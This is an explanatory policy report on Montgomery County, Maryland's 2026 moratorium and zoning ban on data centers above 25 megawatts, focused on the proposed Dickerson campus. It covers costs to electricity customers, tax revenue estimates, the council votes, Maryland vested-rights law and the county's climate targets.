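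Wells (2026), in *Strong Opposition to Expedited Bills 19-26 and 24-26*, raised a better objection to the bills themselves. Neither clearly exempted small data centers, so a moratorium could have blocked ones that hospitals, biotechnology companies and federal laboratories need nearby. The council later solved much of this problem by setting the 25-megawatt threshold.

Clark argued mainly that data centers would bring jobs. He compared them to the railroads and the interstate highways, and asked the council what other plan it had for private-sector jobs with health care and pensions. Most of the work he had in mind is in construction, and Atmosphere expects only about 250 permanent employees at Dickerson.

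### Would the campus raise electricity bills?

If Atmosphere pays for its substation and switchyard as planned, other customers won't have to. But serving a large customer involves other costs besides connecting it.

Montgomery County gets its power through PJM, which operates the grid in Maryland, Virginia and all or part of 11 other states. PJM has to make sure there will be enough power plants on the hottest and coldest days, so it holds capacity auctions, in which plant owners promise to be available. The price depends on supply and the demand PJM expects. Utilities pay that price and pass it on to their customers. When a new data center pushes the price up, everyone in the affected area pays more for all the capacity they use, including people who live hundreds of miles away.

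PJM's capacity price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to about $270 for the next year. Growing demand from data centers was a major cause, along with retiring power plants and changes to the auction rules. PJM buys roughly 135,000 megawatts of capacity, so a $10 increase in the daily price costs its customers almost $500 million a year, and Atmosphere's substation does not reduce that cost.

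A 360-megawatt campus would add only about a quarter of one percent to the capacity PJM needs. When supply is tight, a small addition can raise the price disproportionately, but nobody has published an estimate for Dickerson.

A local ban might not keep electricity bills down. Metchis (2026) told the council that Northern Virginia's data centers were already causing "dramatically rising electricity rates" in Montgomery County. If she is right, and a developer built the same campus in Loudoun, which is on the same regional grid, blocking the one at Dickerson would do little for local bills. A ban would help with regional prices only if it prevented or delayed demand across the grid. It could still spare residents the cost of local equipment if the developer's promises didn't cover all of it.

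The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes restrictions on new technology, denies that data centers have caused higher bills. ITIF's *Time for an 18-Month Moratorium on Data Center Moratoriums* (2026) argues that average US electricity prices have risen about as fast as inflation since 2010, and that the leading developers have promised to pay for the new power they need. But a national average can hide a sharp rise in one region, and the leading developers' promises don't bind Atmosphere.

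ITIF also proposed that the county hold developers to their promises instead of imposing a ban. Gannon had explained in June that this was difficult because dividing up the cost of the grid is a job for state and federal regulators and "cannot be done by County Council fiat". In the summer of 2026, the US House voted 417–3 for a bill that would make states consider charging data centers the full cost of the upgrades they need, according to NACo's *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act*. States could still decline, and the bill needed the Senate's approval.

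### How much tax would the campus pay?

Atmosphere estimates that the campus would bring the county about $758 million in tax revenue over 15 years, a figure that ITIF repeats without giving the assumptions behind it. The average of about $50 million a year is less than 1% of the county's budget of more than $7 billion, but it would still pay for many teachers.

The estimate looks high next to the project's reported cost of $1.4 billion. The county would have to collect 3.6% of that cost every year for 15 years, which is steep for a property tax even before the buildings lose value. The company is probably also counting the computers inside, which can cost several times as much as the buildings and can be taxed by Maryland counties as business property. If so, the revenue depends on who owns the computers, how quickly they lose taxable value and how often the owner replaces them. Mark Roth,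 who has worked with computers for 40 years, told the February forum that everything inside would be obsolete in three to five years. He meant this as a criticism, but frequent replacement would help the county's tax revenue as long as the tenant kept buying.

A study of neighboring Prince George's County estimates that a 300-megawatt data center would pay that county $19.9 million a year, according to Maryland Tech Council's *New study Prince George’s County mid-sized data center would generate $1 billion*. Scaled up to 360 megawatts, that is about $24 million a year, or $358 million over 15 years, less than half of Atmosphere's estimate of $758 million. The Tech Council and three construction unions, including Clark's, were among those who commissioned the study, and they had no reason to prefer a low number because they wanted data centers built. Different tax rates or different guesses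 about the computers might explain the gap, but the county council has no good reason to rely on Atmosphere's estimate until Atmosphere publishes its calculation.

Supporters also cite Loudoun County. Kelly Schulz of the Tech Council told the February hearing that officials there have reported $26 in tax for every dollar of public services that data centers use. A high ratio makes sense because data centers have few employees and add no children to the schools. But the ratio covers only services that the county provides, so it leaves out higher electricity bills. It would also be the same regardless of how many data centers were built.

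Tax breaks could shrink the benefit. Maryland has exempted qualifying data centers from sales tax on equipment and allowed counties to reduce or waive their property tax. Bills in the 2026 state session proposed to repeal both, according to Nature Forward's *Data Center Bills for MDGA2026*. Gannon therefore asked for an estimate of the benefit after subtracting incentives, emergency services and other public costs.

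The county's budget office concluded that the moratorium would "not affect County revenues or expenditures". ITIF mocked this, with some justification, since a county can lose money by turning away a taxpayer. An 18-month pause would only postpone the revenue if the campus still went ahead, but the county would lose it entirely if Atmosphere gave up, as Wallace had warned in February that it might.

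## What did the committees back on July 22, and what became law?

By mid-July 2026 the council had three proposals: Glass's six-month moratorium, Jawando's two-year moratorium, and the January draft, which would have allowed data centers in industrial zones. The sponsors of the January draft abandoned it on July 15. In a memo to the rest of the council, Fani-González and colleagues wrote that the county needed more "space and time" to develop safeguards for hyperscale data centers. They had told the council's staff to write an "overriding amendment" to ZTA 26-01 that would define hyperscale data centers and prohibit them in every zone.

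They also wanted the council to pass its own moratorium, even though Elrich's order was already in force. This was a big change for Fani-González, who had opposed a moratorium in February. Mo-Co Alliance's *18 Month Moratorium + Companion Prohibition ZTA Passes at MoCo Council* (2026), a post on the Montgomery Countryside Alliance's website, credits the calls, emails and testimony of the group's supporters, which probably explain part of the change. The primary may also have contributed, since Jawando had just won it after proposing the longer of the two moratoriums.

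The sponsors also cited "regulatory certainty," because they wanted everyone to know the rules while the council worked on better ones. Robert Montejo, a lawyer for data center developers, told S&P Global (2026), a financial information company, that broad moratoriums create uncertainty and can send investors elsewhere. Both views have some merit, because under a ban a company knows it can't build now but doesn't know what it could build in 2028.

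Atmosphere and Terra wrote to the council on July 17 that the project would spend more than $70 million on its electrical substation, at no cost to taxpayers or other electricity customers, The Banner reported. State law may have required some of this anyway. The Utility RELIEF Act, which Governor Moore signed in May, makes data centers pay for their own energy upgrades, according to S&P Global.

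### The committee votes on July 22

The Economic Development Committee met in the morning to consider the two moratorium bills. Montgomery County Council's *Committee Agenda* lists its four members as Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles, who sponsored the January draft, and Glass, who sponsored the six-month bill. Jawando wasn't a member, but he spoke at the meeting. According to Mo-Co Alliance, the council's staff had already prepared an amendment extending Glass's bill from six months to 18 and had left Jawando's bill unchanged. The committee sent the 18-month version to the full council.

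In the afternoon the Planning, Housing and Parks Committee (Friedson, Fani-González and Jawando) advanced the rewritten zoning change. Neither The Banner's account of the day nor Food & Water Watch's *Montgomery County, MD Committees Advance 18-Month Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives a vote count for either committee. But The Banner reported that eight council members already supported the 18-month pause, and the bill needed only six votes, so it was very likely to pass on July 28.

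The Banner and the Washington Examiner both describe the 18-month length as a compromise between six months and two years. It is closer to two years, which Jawando favored. Council members defended the need for a pause more than its length. Jawando said there was a lot to work out with the community. Others wanted time to decide on rules for large data centers and to see the results of a state study of how data centers affect nearby communities. None of the members quoted that day tied the 18 months to a schedule for this work.

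Other governments had recently chosen longer or shorter pauses. Prince George's County had adopted a two-year ban in early July, and New York had just ordered a one-year statewide pause. The Bipartisan Policy Center counted 54 local moratoriums nationwide by the end of July, according to S&P Global.

The Countryside Alliance had asked its supporters to push for the full two years at the committee meetings, but its allies welcomed 18 months. Kevin Walton of the Climate Coalition Montgomery County said there was now time to consider where hyperscale data centers could go and how they would affect the county's climate goals and its "historically burdened communities". His coalition wanted the county to consult residents and experts before setting standards, which the committees' votes did not guarantee.

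### The full council votes on July 28

The council passed the zoning change and then the moratorium, both 11–0. WTOP News' *Montgomery County Council approves 18-month moratorium on data centers* (2026) also reported a unanimous vote on the moratorium. According to Montgomery Community Media, Glass sponsored the bill, and Jawando and Balcombe supported it. Glass had been unable to find a cosponsor in the spring.

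The Montgomery County Council agenda for January 20, when the zoning change was first proposed, lists Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles as its lead sponsors. The same three announced the rewrite in July. Montgomery Community Media mistakenly credited the change to Friedson, probably because he chairs the committee that reviewed it.

Atmosphere's chief executive, Chuck McBride, said he was "disappointed" and called Dickerson a "unique redevelopment opportunity". Fani-González told The Banner that the company couldn't appeal the new moratorium ("It's done"), but that was too strong, because a company can still challenge a law in court. This law may be harder to challenge than Elrich's order because it went through public hearings, as The Banner pointed out.

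The zoning ban took effect on August 17. The moratorium was to take effect as soon as Elrich signed it. He had ten days after receiving the bill to sign or veto it, and under the county charter it would become law if he did neither. The 18-month moratorium should therefore end between late January and mid-February 2028, if it runs from the day the law took effect.

| | Moratorium law | Zoning ban |
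|---|---|---|
| Official name | Expedited Bill 19-26 | ZTA 26-01, Ordinance 20-35 |
| What it stops | Processing and approval of permits for large data centers | Use of land for large data centers, in every zone |
| Projects already proposed | Covered unless they have building permits | Covered unless an earlier approval protects them |
| Existing data centers | Can keep running | Can keep running |
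| Start | When the bill became law | August 17, 2026 |
| End | Early 2028 | None set |

### What the two measures prohibit

The new rules define a data center as "a building or group of buildings" that houses computers, storage equipment or network systems to store, manage, process and transmit digital data. Its "aggregate monthly electricity demand", actual or projected, must also reach 25 megawatts, according to the text The Banner quoted. The rules don't apply to facilities below that threshold.

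Under the moratorium, county officials may not process or approve permits for large data centers. S&P Global reported that it covers every project that has not yet received its building permits, so applications filed before July are not exempt. This is a common cutoff, since a company with a building permit may have started construction, while an applicant has mostly spent money on lawyers and engineers.

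The zoning ban applies at an earlier stage, so a developer can no longer ask the hearing examiner to approve a large data center.

Neither measure binds the state. The Maryland Department of the Environment can keep reviewing Atmosphere's applications to take water from the Potomac and return it, and could grant both while the county still prohibits the campus. Rockville is outside the county's zoning and issues its own building permits, so the moratorium probably doesn't apply there.

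### Did the Dickerson exemption survive?

Almost certainly not, although Gannon (2026) had complained in June that Glass's original bill exempted the campus.

The reports from after the vote all indicate that the pause covers the Dickerson project. Montgomery Community Media wrote that the pause affects the project, and Nature Forward wrote that the county's measures stop Atmosphere from moving forward with its permit applications and from starting construction. The rule about building permits also supports this, since Atmosphere had none. McBride would also have had little reason to be disappointed if his project had kept an exemption.

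The change probably mattered more to Atmosphere than the extra 12 months did. A moratorium of any length with an exception for Dickerson would have stopped hypothetical projects and let the county's one large actual project continue. Atmosphere can still argue that the 2024 approval protects it, but it would have to rely on its rights as a landowner rather than on an exception in the bill.

### What does "aggregate monthly electricity demand" mean?

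The phrase is awkward because a megawatt measures the rate of electricity use, while a month's total would be in megawatt-hours. It has two sensible readings.

The more likely interpretation is peak demand. Utilities measure how much power a large customer draws in each short interval, usually 15 or 30 minutes, and base part of the monthly bill on the highest measurement, which they call the customer's demand for the month. Under this interpretation, a data center is large if its demand for a month is at least 25 megawatts.

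Under the other reading, the threshold applies to average demand, which the county would calculate by dividing the electricity used in a month by the number of hours in that month. A data center would reach the threshold at about 18,250 megawatt-hours a month, which is 25 megawatts multiplied by 730 hours.

Whether "demand" means peak or average demand matters only for projects near the threshold. For example, the measures would cover a data center that peaks at 30 megawatts and averages 80% of that, or 24 megawatts, if "demand" means the peak, but not if it means the average.

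Two things suggest that "demand" means peak rather than average demand. Maryland's Next Generation Energy Act of 2025 uses almost the same phrase to define very large electricity customers, with a threshold of 100 megawatts, and has a separate test for how steadily they use power, which would make little sense if "demand" already meant the average. The state's review of data centers also starts at a peak of 25 megawatts, and the council would have had little reason to choose the same number but measure it differently.

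"Aggregate" most naturally means that the county adds up the demand of all the buildings in a group. But the definition doesn't specify what makes several buildings a group, such as a shared owner, site or substation. It also doesn't specify who projects the demand. A developer's estimate is the easiest to get, but a developer near the threshold has a reason to estimate low. The amount of power the developer has asked the utility to supply would be a better check, since a company that asks for too little won't have enough to run its computers.

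### Four cases

The Dickerson campus, at 300 or 360 megawatts, is covered under any interpretation. Splitting it up wouldn't change that, because its five buildings would average 60 to 72 megawatts each, and each would be a large data center by itself. Even if "demand" meant the monthly average, the campus would have to run at less than a tenth of its capacity to stay under the threshold.

Five 20-megawatt buildings on one site would each be under the threshold, but together they would use 100 megawatts. The phrase "group of buildings" seems to be there for this case, so the measures cover it. A developer might try to avoid the measures by seeking a permit for one building and leaving the other four for later. The word "projected" should let the county count all five if they appear in the developer's plans. Counting them together would be harder if five unrelated companies each owned a building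 on its own lot.

Neither measure covers a single 24-megawatt building, as long as the 24 megawatts include everything in the building. Developers sometimes quote the power for the computers alone. If cooling and other equipment added 20%, the total would be almost 29 megawatts, and the county could not approve the building.

Even a true 24-megawatt project isn't automatically allowed. In a June 12 letter to the Planning Board, *Data Centers in Montgomery County* (2026), the Montgomery County Department of Permitting Services withdrew all its earlier advice on data centers. It noted that the zoning ordinance didn't list them as a use and that it had the authority to decide whether an unlisted use fits within a listed one. The July definition fills the gap only for large data centers, so the owner of a smaller one would have to ask the department which category it belongs in. The answer could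 differ from the one the county gave in 2024.

Existing data centers can stay open. "We are not going to do things that shut existing data centers down," Councilmember Dawn Luedtke said before the vote. Those already in the county are small by current standards. The largest is on a 10-acre site, and Atmosphere's campus would cover 11 times as much land. Mark Clements, of the nonprofit Greater Greater Washington, called even the largest "practically Lilliputian" in a letter supporting the January draft, written before the February hearing (Clements 2026).

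An existing data center that added equipment and went from 15 megawatts to 30 would meet the definition of a large one, and the owner probably could not get permits for the work. Zoning law generally lets a lawful business continue after the rules change, but it often limits how much the business can grow.

### Why pass two measures, and what happens if one expires?

The zoning ban would stop new large data centers, but it wasn't due to take effect until August 17 and might not reach a project that had already won zoning approval. The moratorium could start sooner, and it applies at the permit stage, which every project must go through. It also gave the county a fallback if Atmosphere's challenge to Elrich's order succeeded.

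Without the zoning ban, developers could have spent the 18-month moratorium on permits trying to get large data centers approved under the old communications categories, then applied for building permits when it ended.

The restrictions last longer than the 18 months that most news reports led with. If the moratorium expires in early 2028 and the council has done nothing else, almost nothing would change for a company with a new project. The Department of Permitting Services could process applications for large data centers again, but it would have to refuse them, because a building permit must comply with the zoning ordinance and the ordinance would still not allow large data centers anywhere.

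The exception would be a project with an older approval that protects it from the zoning ban, and Dickerson is the obvious candidate. For such a project, the moratorium would have been the only obstacle, so its end would matter a great deal.

The council could also replace the zoning ban in 2027 but leave the moratorium in place. A developer could then seek zoning approval under the new rules but would still have to wait until 2028 for a building permit. If the council repealed the ban without replacing it, large data centers would again have no category of their own, and the county would again have to decide which existing category fits them.

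The zoning change's ban on large data centers has no end date, so it would stay in place if the council couldn't agree on new rules. Developers therefore have a much stronger reason than opponents to want those rules finished quickly. S&P Global described the change as "temporarily prohibiting" large data centers, which is a fair account of what council members intend. Luedtke, Glass and others presented the measures as time to write rules, and Elrich said of data centers that he believed it was "possible to do them right".

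### The data centers that the measures leave out

The zoning ban blocks only data centers above 25 megawatts, according to Food & Water Watch's *Montgomery County, MD Unanimously Passes 18-Month Moratorium on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). Some people at the July 28 vote held signs calling for an outright ban on AI data centers, Montgomery Community Media reported. Food & Water Watch had reported on July 22 that advocates wanted public input in decisions about all future data centers.

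The neighbors of a 24-megawatt data center would still have to live with its fans and diesel generators. Noise depends heavily on distance, so a medium-sized data center beside an apartment building could bother more people than a much larger one in the woods at Dickerson. A developer could also build several 24-megawatt data centers in different parts of the county, and the measures would cover none of them, however much power they used together.

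The rewrite widened this gap. The January draft had no megawatt threshold, so its standards for noise, diesel generators and distance from neighbors would have applied to smaller data centers too. The sponsors replaced it with a short ban on large data centers, which left the smaller ones under the same general ordinance that council members had called inadequate. Luedtke said that having data centers in the county but no definition of one in its code "was a big problem", and the code still has no definition that covers those under 25 megawatts.

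The council's case for the threshold is mostly that it was targeting large data centers. The July 15 memo was about hyperscale data centers, and Fani-González said on July 22 that the council wanted to make sure "the decision for a large data center is done the right way". The proposal that brought residents to the hearings was also very large. A ban on every data center could have blocked the small ones that hospitals and laboratories use, and might have made it hard for existing owners to replace equipment. Montgomery Planning (2026), the county's planning department, had suggested in January that the council consider separate definitions for data centers of different sizes.

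These are good reasons not to ban small data centers, but weaker reasons to have no rules for them, since the council could have banned the large ones and kept the January standards for the rest. Agreeing on those standards would have taken longer, though, and the sponsors wanted something simple that could pass in two weeks. Reports of Elrich's June order didn't mention a size limit, so the change from his order to the council's law may have let some smaller projects move forward again.

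## Does the 2024 approval protect the Dickerson project from the new rules?

The 2024 approval probably does not protect the project. In Maryland, a landowner usually gains a vested right, meaning a right to build despite later zoning changes, only by obtaining a valid building permit and starting visible construction. Atmosphere has done neither. The 2024 approval settled much less than a building permit would, and Atmosphere no longer wants to build the plan the county approved.

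### How a data center became a cable communications system

Terra Energy applied in December 2023 for two conditional uses, one for data centers and one for a large battery installation. The zoning ordinance had no category for data centers, so Terra applied under "cable communications system". The definition covers hardware such as antennas, cables and amplifiers, as well as structures for "storing, processing, or distributing" digital signals. A data center fits the description of the structures fairly well, but the signals must also be "distributed by wire or cable to subscribing members of the public". That sounds like cable television, not a building that one cloud company might lease for its own computers.

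The hearing examiner, Kathleen Byrne, agreed in one sentence with Terra and the county's planning staff that the data center met the definition. She didn't discuss subscribers.

The category's own standards deal with things like towers, community studios and county franchises, and Byrne found that most didn't apply. None limited noise, water or power. The case therefore depended on the general tests for any conditional use, such as whether the project fits the area's master plan and whether it would cause undue harm to the neighborhood.

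Byrne found that Terra passed. The buildings would stay on heavy industrial land, at least 2,400 feet from the nearest home, and would disturb the area less than the coal plant had. The test for harm also favored Terra, because the normal side effects of a use can't justify a refusal by themselves. The planning staff counted generator noise, fan noise and vibration as normal side effects of a data center. (The staff also wrote that the project would cause no vibration, and no noise except from generators during power failures, which is hard to reconcile with fans that run all day.)

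The hearing took one day, October 3, 2024, and Terra's vice president was the company's only witness. Caroline Taylor, speaking for the Montgomery Countryside Alliance and the Sugarloaf Citizens Association, raised concerns about the river but didn't oppose the project outright. Byrne approved both uses on November 20.

### Seven buildings, not two

Byrne's decision for the Montgomery County Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings covers seven data centers of about 37,000 square feet each, in groups of two and five. Atmosphere also gives seven as the original number in its 2026 petition. Nature Forward gives the number as two, perhaps because it counted only one part of the site or confused the buildings with the two conditional uses. It also says the Planning Board approved the project, but the board only recommended approval.

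Atmosphere may be buying just the part of Terra's plan with five buildings. That part covered up to 109 acres, and Atmosphere wants to put five data centers on about 110. The new buildings are probably much larger, though. Fitting 300 megawatts into five buildings of 37,000 square feet would take about 1,600 watts per square foot, an extraordinary density unless 37,000 square feet is only the ground floor. Byrne gave no figure for the project's power, so her decision doesn't show that the county ever accepted a campus of 300 or 360 megawatts.

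### What the approval left for later

Terra had asked for a "general approval", with the details to follow at each phase. Taylor questioned whether a hearing examiner could grant one. Byrne agreed that she couldn't, and said she had judged the application against the ordinary standards instead. But Terra hadn't given her much to judge. It hadn't submitted specific landscaping or lighting plans, or committed to either air or liquid cooling.

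Byrne addressed these gaps with conditions. Montgomery County's planning staff had recommended in *Dickerson Power Plant Conditional Use No. CU202413* that Terra return with detailed plans at each phase and that the hearing examiner decide each time whether the change was major or minor. Byrne was stricter about changes, requiring a major modification (a new application with detailed plans) if Terra altered its site plan in any way or chose liquid cooling.

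Terra also had to record its lot boundaries and amend an older zoning approval for the power plant before the county could issue any building permit. County agencies still had to review its plans for wells, septic systems, stormwater and fire access.

Nobody appealed. Taylor promised not to, in exchange for Terra asking Byrne to add two conditions that Taylor wanted. Byrne added them on December 5, 2024, in the Montgomery County Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings' *Amendment to the Hearing Examiner's Report and Decision*. One condition prohibits cooling the data centers with groundwater. The other requires backup power from batteries, natural gas generators or some newer method, and allows diesel as a primary fuel only if the developer shows a need for it and installs emission controls. Steven Findlay of the Sugarloaf group was partly right when he told the council that Terra had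 agreed not to use diesel generators.

Taylor (2026) told the council that Terra had received only a "conceptual approval", which it wanted so it could sign leases before doing the rest of the work. Atmosphere's lawyers, Wallace and Cirner (2026), told the council that the approval "remains in effect", but in the May petition they called the campus "preliminarily approved". Both descriptions can be true, but the second would be awkward for Atmosphere in court because it suggests that the company knew the county still had important decisions to make.

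### Why Atmosphere filed an amendment

Atmosphere needed a major modification because it had changed the layout and chosen water cooling. Its December 2025 application and May 2026 petition still used the category "cable communications system". A county review committee was due to discuss the application on June 2, and the Planning Board expected to hold a hearing around the end of July, according to Action Network. The hearing examiner would then hold her own hearing.

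Atmosphere's affiliate, Atmosphere DC Dickerson Property Owner, promised in its petition to comply with all the 2024 conditions. The limit on diesel might have been the hardest to meet. The affiliate proposed diesel generators with emission controls, but the condition mentions batteries and natural gas as alternatives, so Atmosphere would have had to explain why those wouldn't work.

Asking for a new decision also exposed the project to any change in the law before the examiner ruled. Atmosphere could have avoided this only by building Terra's plan exactly as Byrne approved it, with air cooling, and arguing that it needed no further decision from her. But it had designed a different campus, and it would still have needed building permits for Terra's.

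### The executive order and a new interpretation

Elrich said on June 12 that his six-month pause was not "a judgement on any specific proposal" and that the Planning Board could keep working with Atmosphere while the county withheld permits, according to WTOP. The order alone would have delayed the project by at most six months, and perhaps less, because Atmosphere still had to go through several reviews.

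The DPS letter of the same day was a bigger threat. It withdrew the department's earlier advice on data centers. DPS can match an unlisted use to a listed one if the two are similar in impact, nature, function and duration. But the department's director told the Planning Board that data centers weren't similar to any listed use and so were "not currently approved uses" in the county (Sabbakhan, 2026).

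Sabbakhan didn't explain why data centers failed the test. The department would refuse permit applications only while Elrich's order lasted, but Sabbakhan gave no end date for the new interpretation.

Council president Natali Fani-González described the law differently that day, saying in a written statement reported by MyMCMedia that the current code treated a data center as a cable communications system.

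### Atmosphere's appeal

On July 16, Elrich confirmed that Atmosphere had appealed his order. The Banner reported that the company filed with the Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings, while Nature Forward describes the challenge as "in court". The Banner is probably right, because it was more specific and reported the appeal as the news broke. Nature Forward quotes Atmosphere's claim that the county "impermissibly [changed] its mind" about what a cable communications system is.

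Neither The Banner nor Nature Forward reported what remedy Atmosphere wanted. It was probably a ruling that data centers still count as cable communications systems and that DPS must process the company's applications.

Atmosphere had a reasonable case. Byrne had sent her 2024 decision to two DPS officials and a county attorney, and the county left it in place. DPS then reversed its position without giving reasons. It also applied a test meant for land uses that fit no existing category, although Byrne had already found that a data center fits one.

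But an agency can generally correct a mistaken interpretation, and the phrase "subscribing members of the public" is a good reason to think the old one was mistaken. Byrne's decision covered one application, so it didn't necessarily bind DPS in later cases. The county's position would have been stronger if Sabbakhan had made this argument in the letter.

No ruling had been publicly reported by early December 2026. A win would now bring Atmosphere little immediate benefit, because Elrich's order was due to expire on December 12 and the council's moratorium and zoning ban apply to large data centers regardless of what "cable communications system" means.

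The zoning ban also affected the hearing on Atmosphere's amendment, which the county had scheduled for November 12 and 13. After the ban took effect in August, the examiner could approve a large data center only if Atmosphere persuaded her that the old law still applied. Barnes reported at the end of September that the proposal was on hold, and no report has emerged that the hearing took place.

### Maryland's rule on vested rights

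In Maryland, the government can change the rules for a landowner's project until late in the process.

In the leading case, *Prince George's County v. Sunrise Development* (1993), Maryland's highest court required a valid permit and construction that a reasonable member of the public would recognize as the start of the building. Sunrise lost even though it had a building permit and had done a little foundation work. In *Town of Sykesville v. West Shore Communications* (1996), a lower appeals court added that the owner must have started in good faith, meaning intending to finish. Money spent on land, engineers and lawyers isn't enough without construction.

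Two other decisions dealt with special exceptions, an older name for conditional uses. In *Powell v. Calvert County* (2002), the state's highest court held that an owner couldn't gain a vested right from a special exception while opponents were still challenging it in court. In *Layton v. Howard County Board of Appeals* (2007), the county changed its zoning law while a case about an animal sanctuary was in the courts. The court held that the new law applied unless the owners already had a vested right.

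Applied to Dickerson, the rule works like this:

1. **Did the county approve the use?** Yes, in 2024, and the decision became final without an appeal. The county could argue that Byrne chose the wrong category. In *Marzullo v. Kahl* (2001), which was about a snake breeder, Maryland's highest court refused to find a vested right in a use that the zoning had never allowed. But the county would then be attacking its own examiner's decision two years later, and it has easier arguments.
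2. **Does Atmosphere have a building permit?** No. Under the 2024 conditions, the county couldn't even issue one until the landowner had recorded the lots and changed the old power plant approval.
3. **Has it started visible construction?** No. The petition's schedule starts with a meeting, erosion controls and demolition, and the company presented all of these as future work. The power lines and river intake don't count, because Pepco built them for a coal plant.
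4. **Does the pending amendment help?** No. An application doesn't freeze the law in Maryland, so the examiner has to apply the rules in force when she decides.

The claim already fails at the second and third steps. The 2024 approval may also have expired. Byrne's conditions set no deadline, but zoning laws often cancel approvals that go unused for a fixed period, commonly two years, and November 2026 was the two-year mark. If the county's law has such a limit, Terra or Atmosphere would need an extension or an argument that the pauses suspended the deadline.

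Developers can fare better against moratoriums in other states. Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* reports that a North Carolina judge exempted a developer from Chatham County's moratorium. The developer had spent $11 million planning a 750-megawatt project.

### Did the council need a clause about building permits?

Glass planned in the spring to make the restrictions retroactive. The moratorium does this by covering every project without a building permit, a cutoff reported by S&P Global.

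The result for Dickerson would probably have been the same without such a clause, because under Maryland law a new zoning law applies to any project without a vested right. The clause is still useful because it removes an argument about what the council intended. It is also more generous to developers than the court-made rule, because it exempts a company that has a building permit but has not started work on its site, even though that company would have no vested right under *Sunrise*.

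### Could Atmosphere argue that the county misled it?

Atmosphere could instead argue estoppel, a doctrine that can stop a government from reversing a position that someone has reasonably relied on at great expense. Atmosphere could build on Wallace's February complaint that a moratorium would be unfair, and point out that it started designing its campus immediately after the 2024 approval.

It is hard to show that the reliance was reasonable. Byrne had told Terra that a change of plan would need a new decision, and an examiner could reject the change. By February 2026, residents were demanding a moratorium and Elrich was considering one, so the company spent anything after that at its own risk. Atmosphere also doesn't own the land, and it had not yet spent the $70 million it promised for a substation.

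Maryland's courts have been skeptical of such claims. In *Maryland Reclamation Associates v. Harford County* (2010), a company had bought land for a rubble landfill after the county included the site in its waste plan. The county then changed its zoning, and the state's highest court ruled against the company. Atmosphere's position looks stronger because it can point to a zoning approval, but weaker because it hasn't yet completed its purchase.

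A separate argument is that the county acted in bad faith. If officials deliberately stalled an application until they could change the law, a court might refuse to let the county benefit from the change. Elrich said in February that he wanted to stop Dickerson's remaining approvals. But he said so publicly, while arguing for better rules, and a government may change its zoning because a particular proposal has revealed a problem.

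The timing doesn't look suspicious. Atmosphere would have waited about 11 months from its first filing to the November hearing. Terra waited more than nine months, partly because it asked for a postponement. To show bad faith, Atmosphere would need stronger evidence, such as messages in which officials agreed to delay its application.

### Is it true that developers "can't appeal"?

Fani-González told The Banner in July that Atmosphere couldn't appeal the new moratorium. She was right if she meant an appeal like the one against Elrich's order. The county's zoning examiners and Board of Appeals can review decisions by county officials, but they can't strike down a law the council passed.

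Atmosphere could ask a circuit court to declare either measure invalid, or it could apply for a permit and challenge DPS's refusal. It could claim a vested right in either case, though the claim would probably fail for the reasons above.

It would also struggle to show that the county had taken its property without compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that moratoriums totaling 32 months were not automatically a taking, and Montgomery's lasts 18 months. The zoning ban has no end date, but the land can still be used for other industrial purposes, including the battery installation that Byrne approved next to the data centers.

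A challenge to the council's procedure might be more promising, at least against the zoning ban. The council must hold a public hearing before it changes the zoning text, but its February hearing was on the permissive January draft. It adopted the ban 13 days after the sponsors announced the rewrite. If it held no new hearing on the rewrite, Atmosphere could argue that the public never had a proper chance to comment on the ban. The county would answer that both versions were about where data centers could go, and that a council has to be able to amend a proposal after hearing from the public.

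This argument is weaker against the moratorium. At the June hearing, the council took testimony on pauses of six months and two years, and anyone who spoke about those had a fair chance to address an 18-month one. If a court struck down only the zoning ban, Atmosphere still couldn't get a building permit before early 2028. But it could ask for its zoning hearing again, and DPS's claim that data centers fit no category would matter again.

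## Do the measures help the county meet its climate goals?

The measures help mainly by keeping the county's recorded emissions from rising. A full-size campus at Dickerson would increase them by roughly 10%. But blocking it doesn't cut the county's current emissions, and if the same computers go to Virginia instead, global emissions may be no lower than if the campus were built.

### The targets, and how far away they are

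The county aims to cut its greenhouse gas emissions from 2005 levels by 80% by 2027 and 100% by 2035, according to Conduit Street's *Montgomery Climate Action Report Highlights Major Successes* (2022). The earlier goal was an 80% cut by 2050. The council decided in a 2017 resolution that the county had to do "much more, much faster" (reproduced in Montgomery County Planning Department, 2020). The Climate Action Plan of June 2021 is the county's strategy for meeting the new targets.

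The Metropolitan Washington Council of Governments (COG), an association of 24 local governments, compiles the county's emissions inventory. In 2023, the latest year covered, emissions were 32% below 2005 levels, even though the population had grown by 16%, according to The MoCo Show's *Montgomery County Greenhouse Gas Emissions Drop 32% Since 2005 Despite Population Growth*. The drop had already reached 30% in 2020, but the pandemic kept many people from driving that year.

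The county's announcement gave percentages and not tons, but the tons are easy to estimate. The 30% cut by 2020 came to 3.97 million metric tons, according to MyMCMedia's *County's Greenhouse Gas Emissions Decreased 30 Percent Over 15-Year Period*. That puts the 2005 total at about 13.2 million and the 2023 total at about 9 million. (The rounded totals in MoCo360's *County saw 30% decrease in greenhouse gas emissions between 2005 and 2020* (2023), 13 million and 9 million, fit this.)

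To meet the 2027 target, the county would have to cut its emissions to about 2.6 million tons. It cut an average of 235,000 tons a year between 2005 and 2023, and would have needed to cut almost seven times as much each year after that. So it will almost certainly miss the target, with or without data centers. The July measures can't do much about that. Atmosphere was still waiting for a zoning hearing in late 2026 and could hardly have had five buildings running by the end of 2027, so the campus matters for the 2035 target instead.

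### How the county counts electricity from elsewhere

Energy use in homes and businesses accounted for 49% of the county's measured emissions in 2020, and transportation for 40%, according to Montgomery County's *Climate Action Progress*. Much of the energy that homes and businesses use is electricity from power plants outside the county. The Metropolitan Washington Council of Governments counts the electricity used in a place, wherever it was generated, as reflected in its *Metropolitan Washington Community-Wide Greenhouse Gas Inventory Summary Factsheet* (2018). In this kind of inventory, the analyst multiplies the megawatt-hours used in the county by an average emission rate for the regional grid.

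Counting emissions where electricity is used has some odd results at Dickerson. The old plant burned its coal inside the county, but most of the emissions belonged to the places that used the power. A data center on the same site would burn almost nothing except diesel in its backup generators, but the county would have to count the emissions from all of its electricity, even if every customer lived in California. Similarly, Montgomery residents who use a chatbot running in Loudoun County add to Loudoun's total rather than their own county's.

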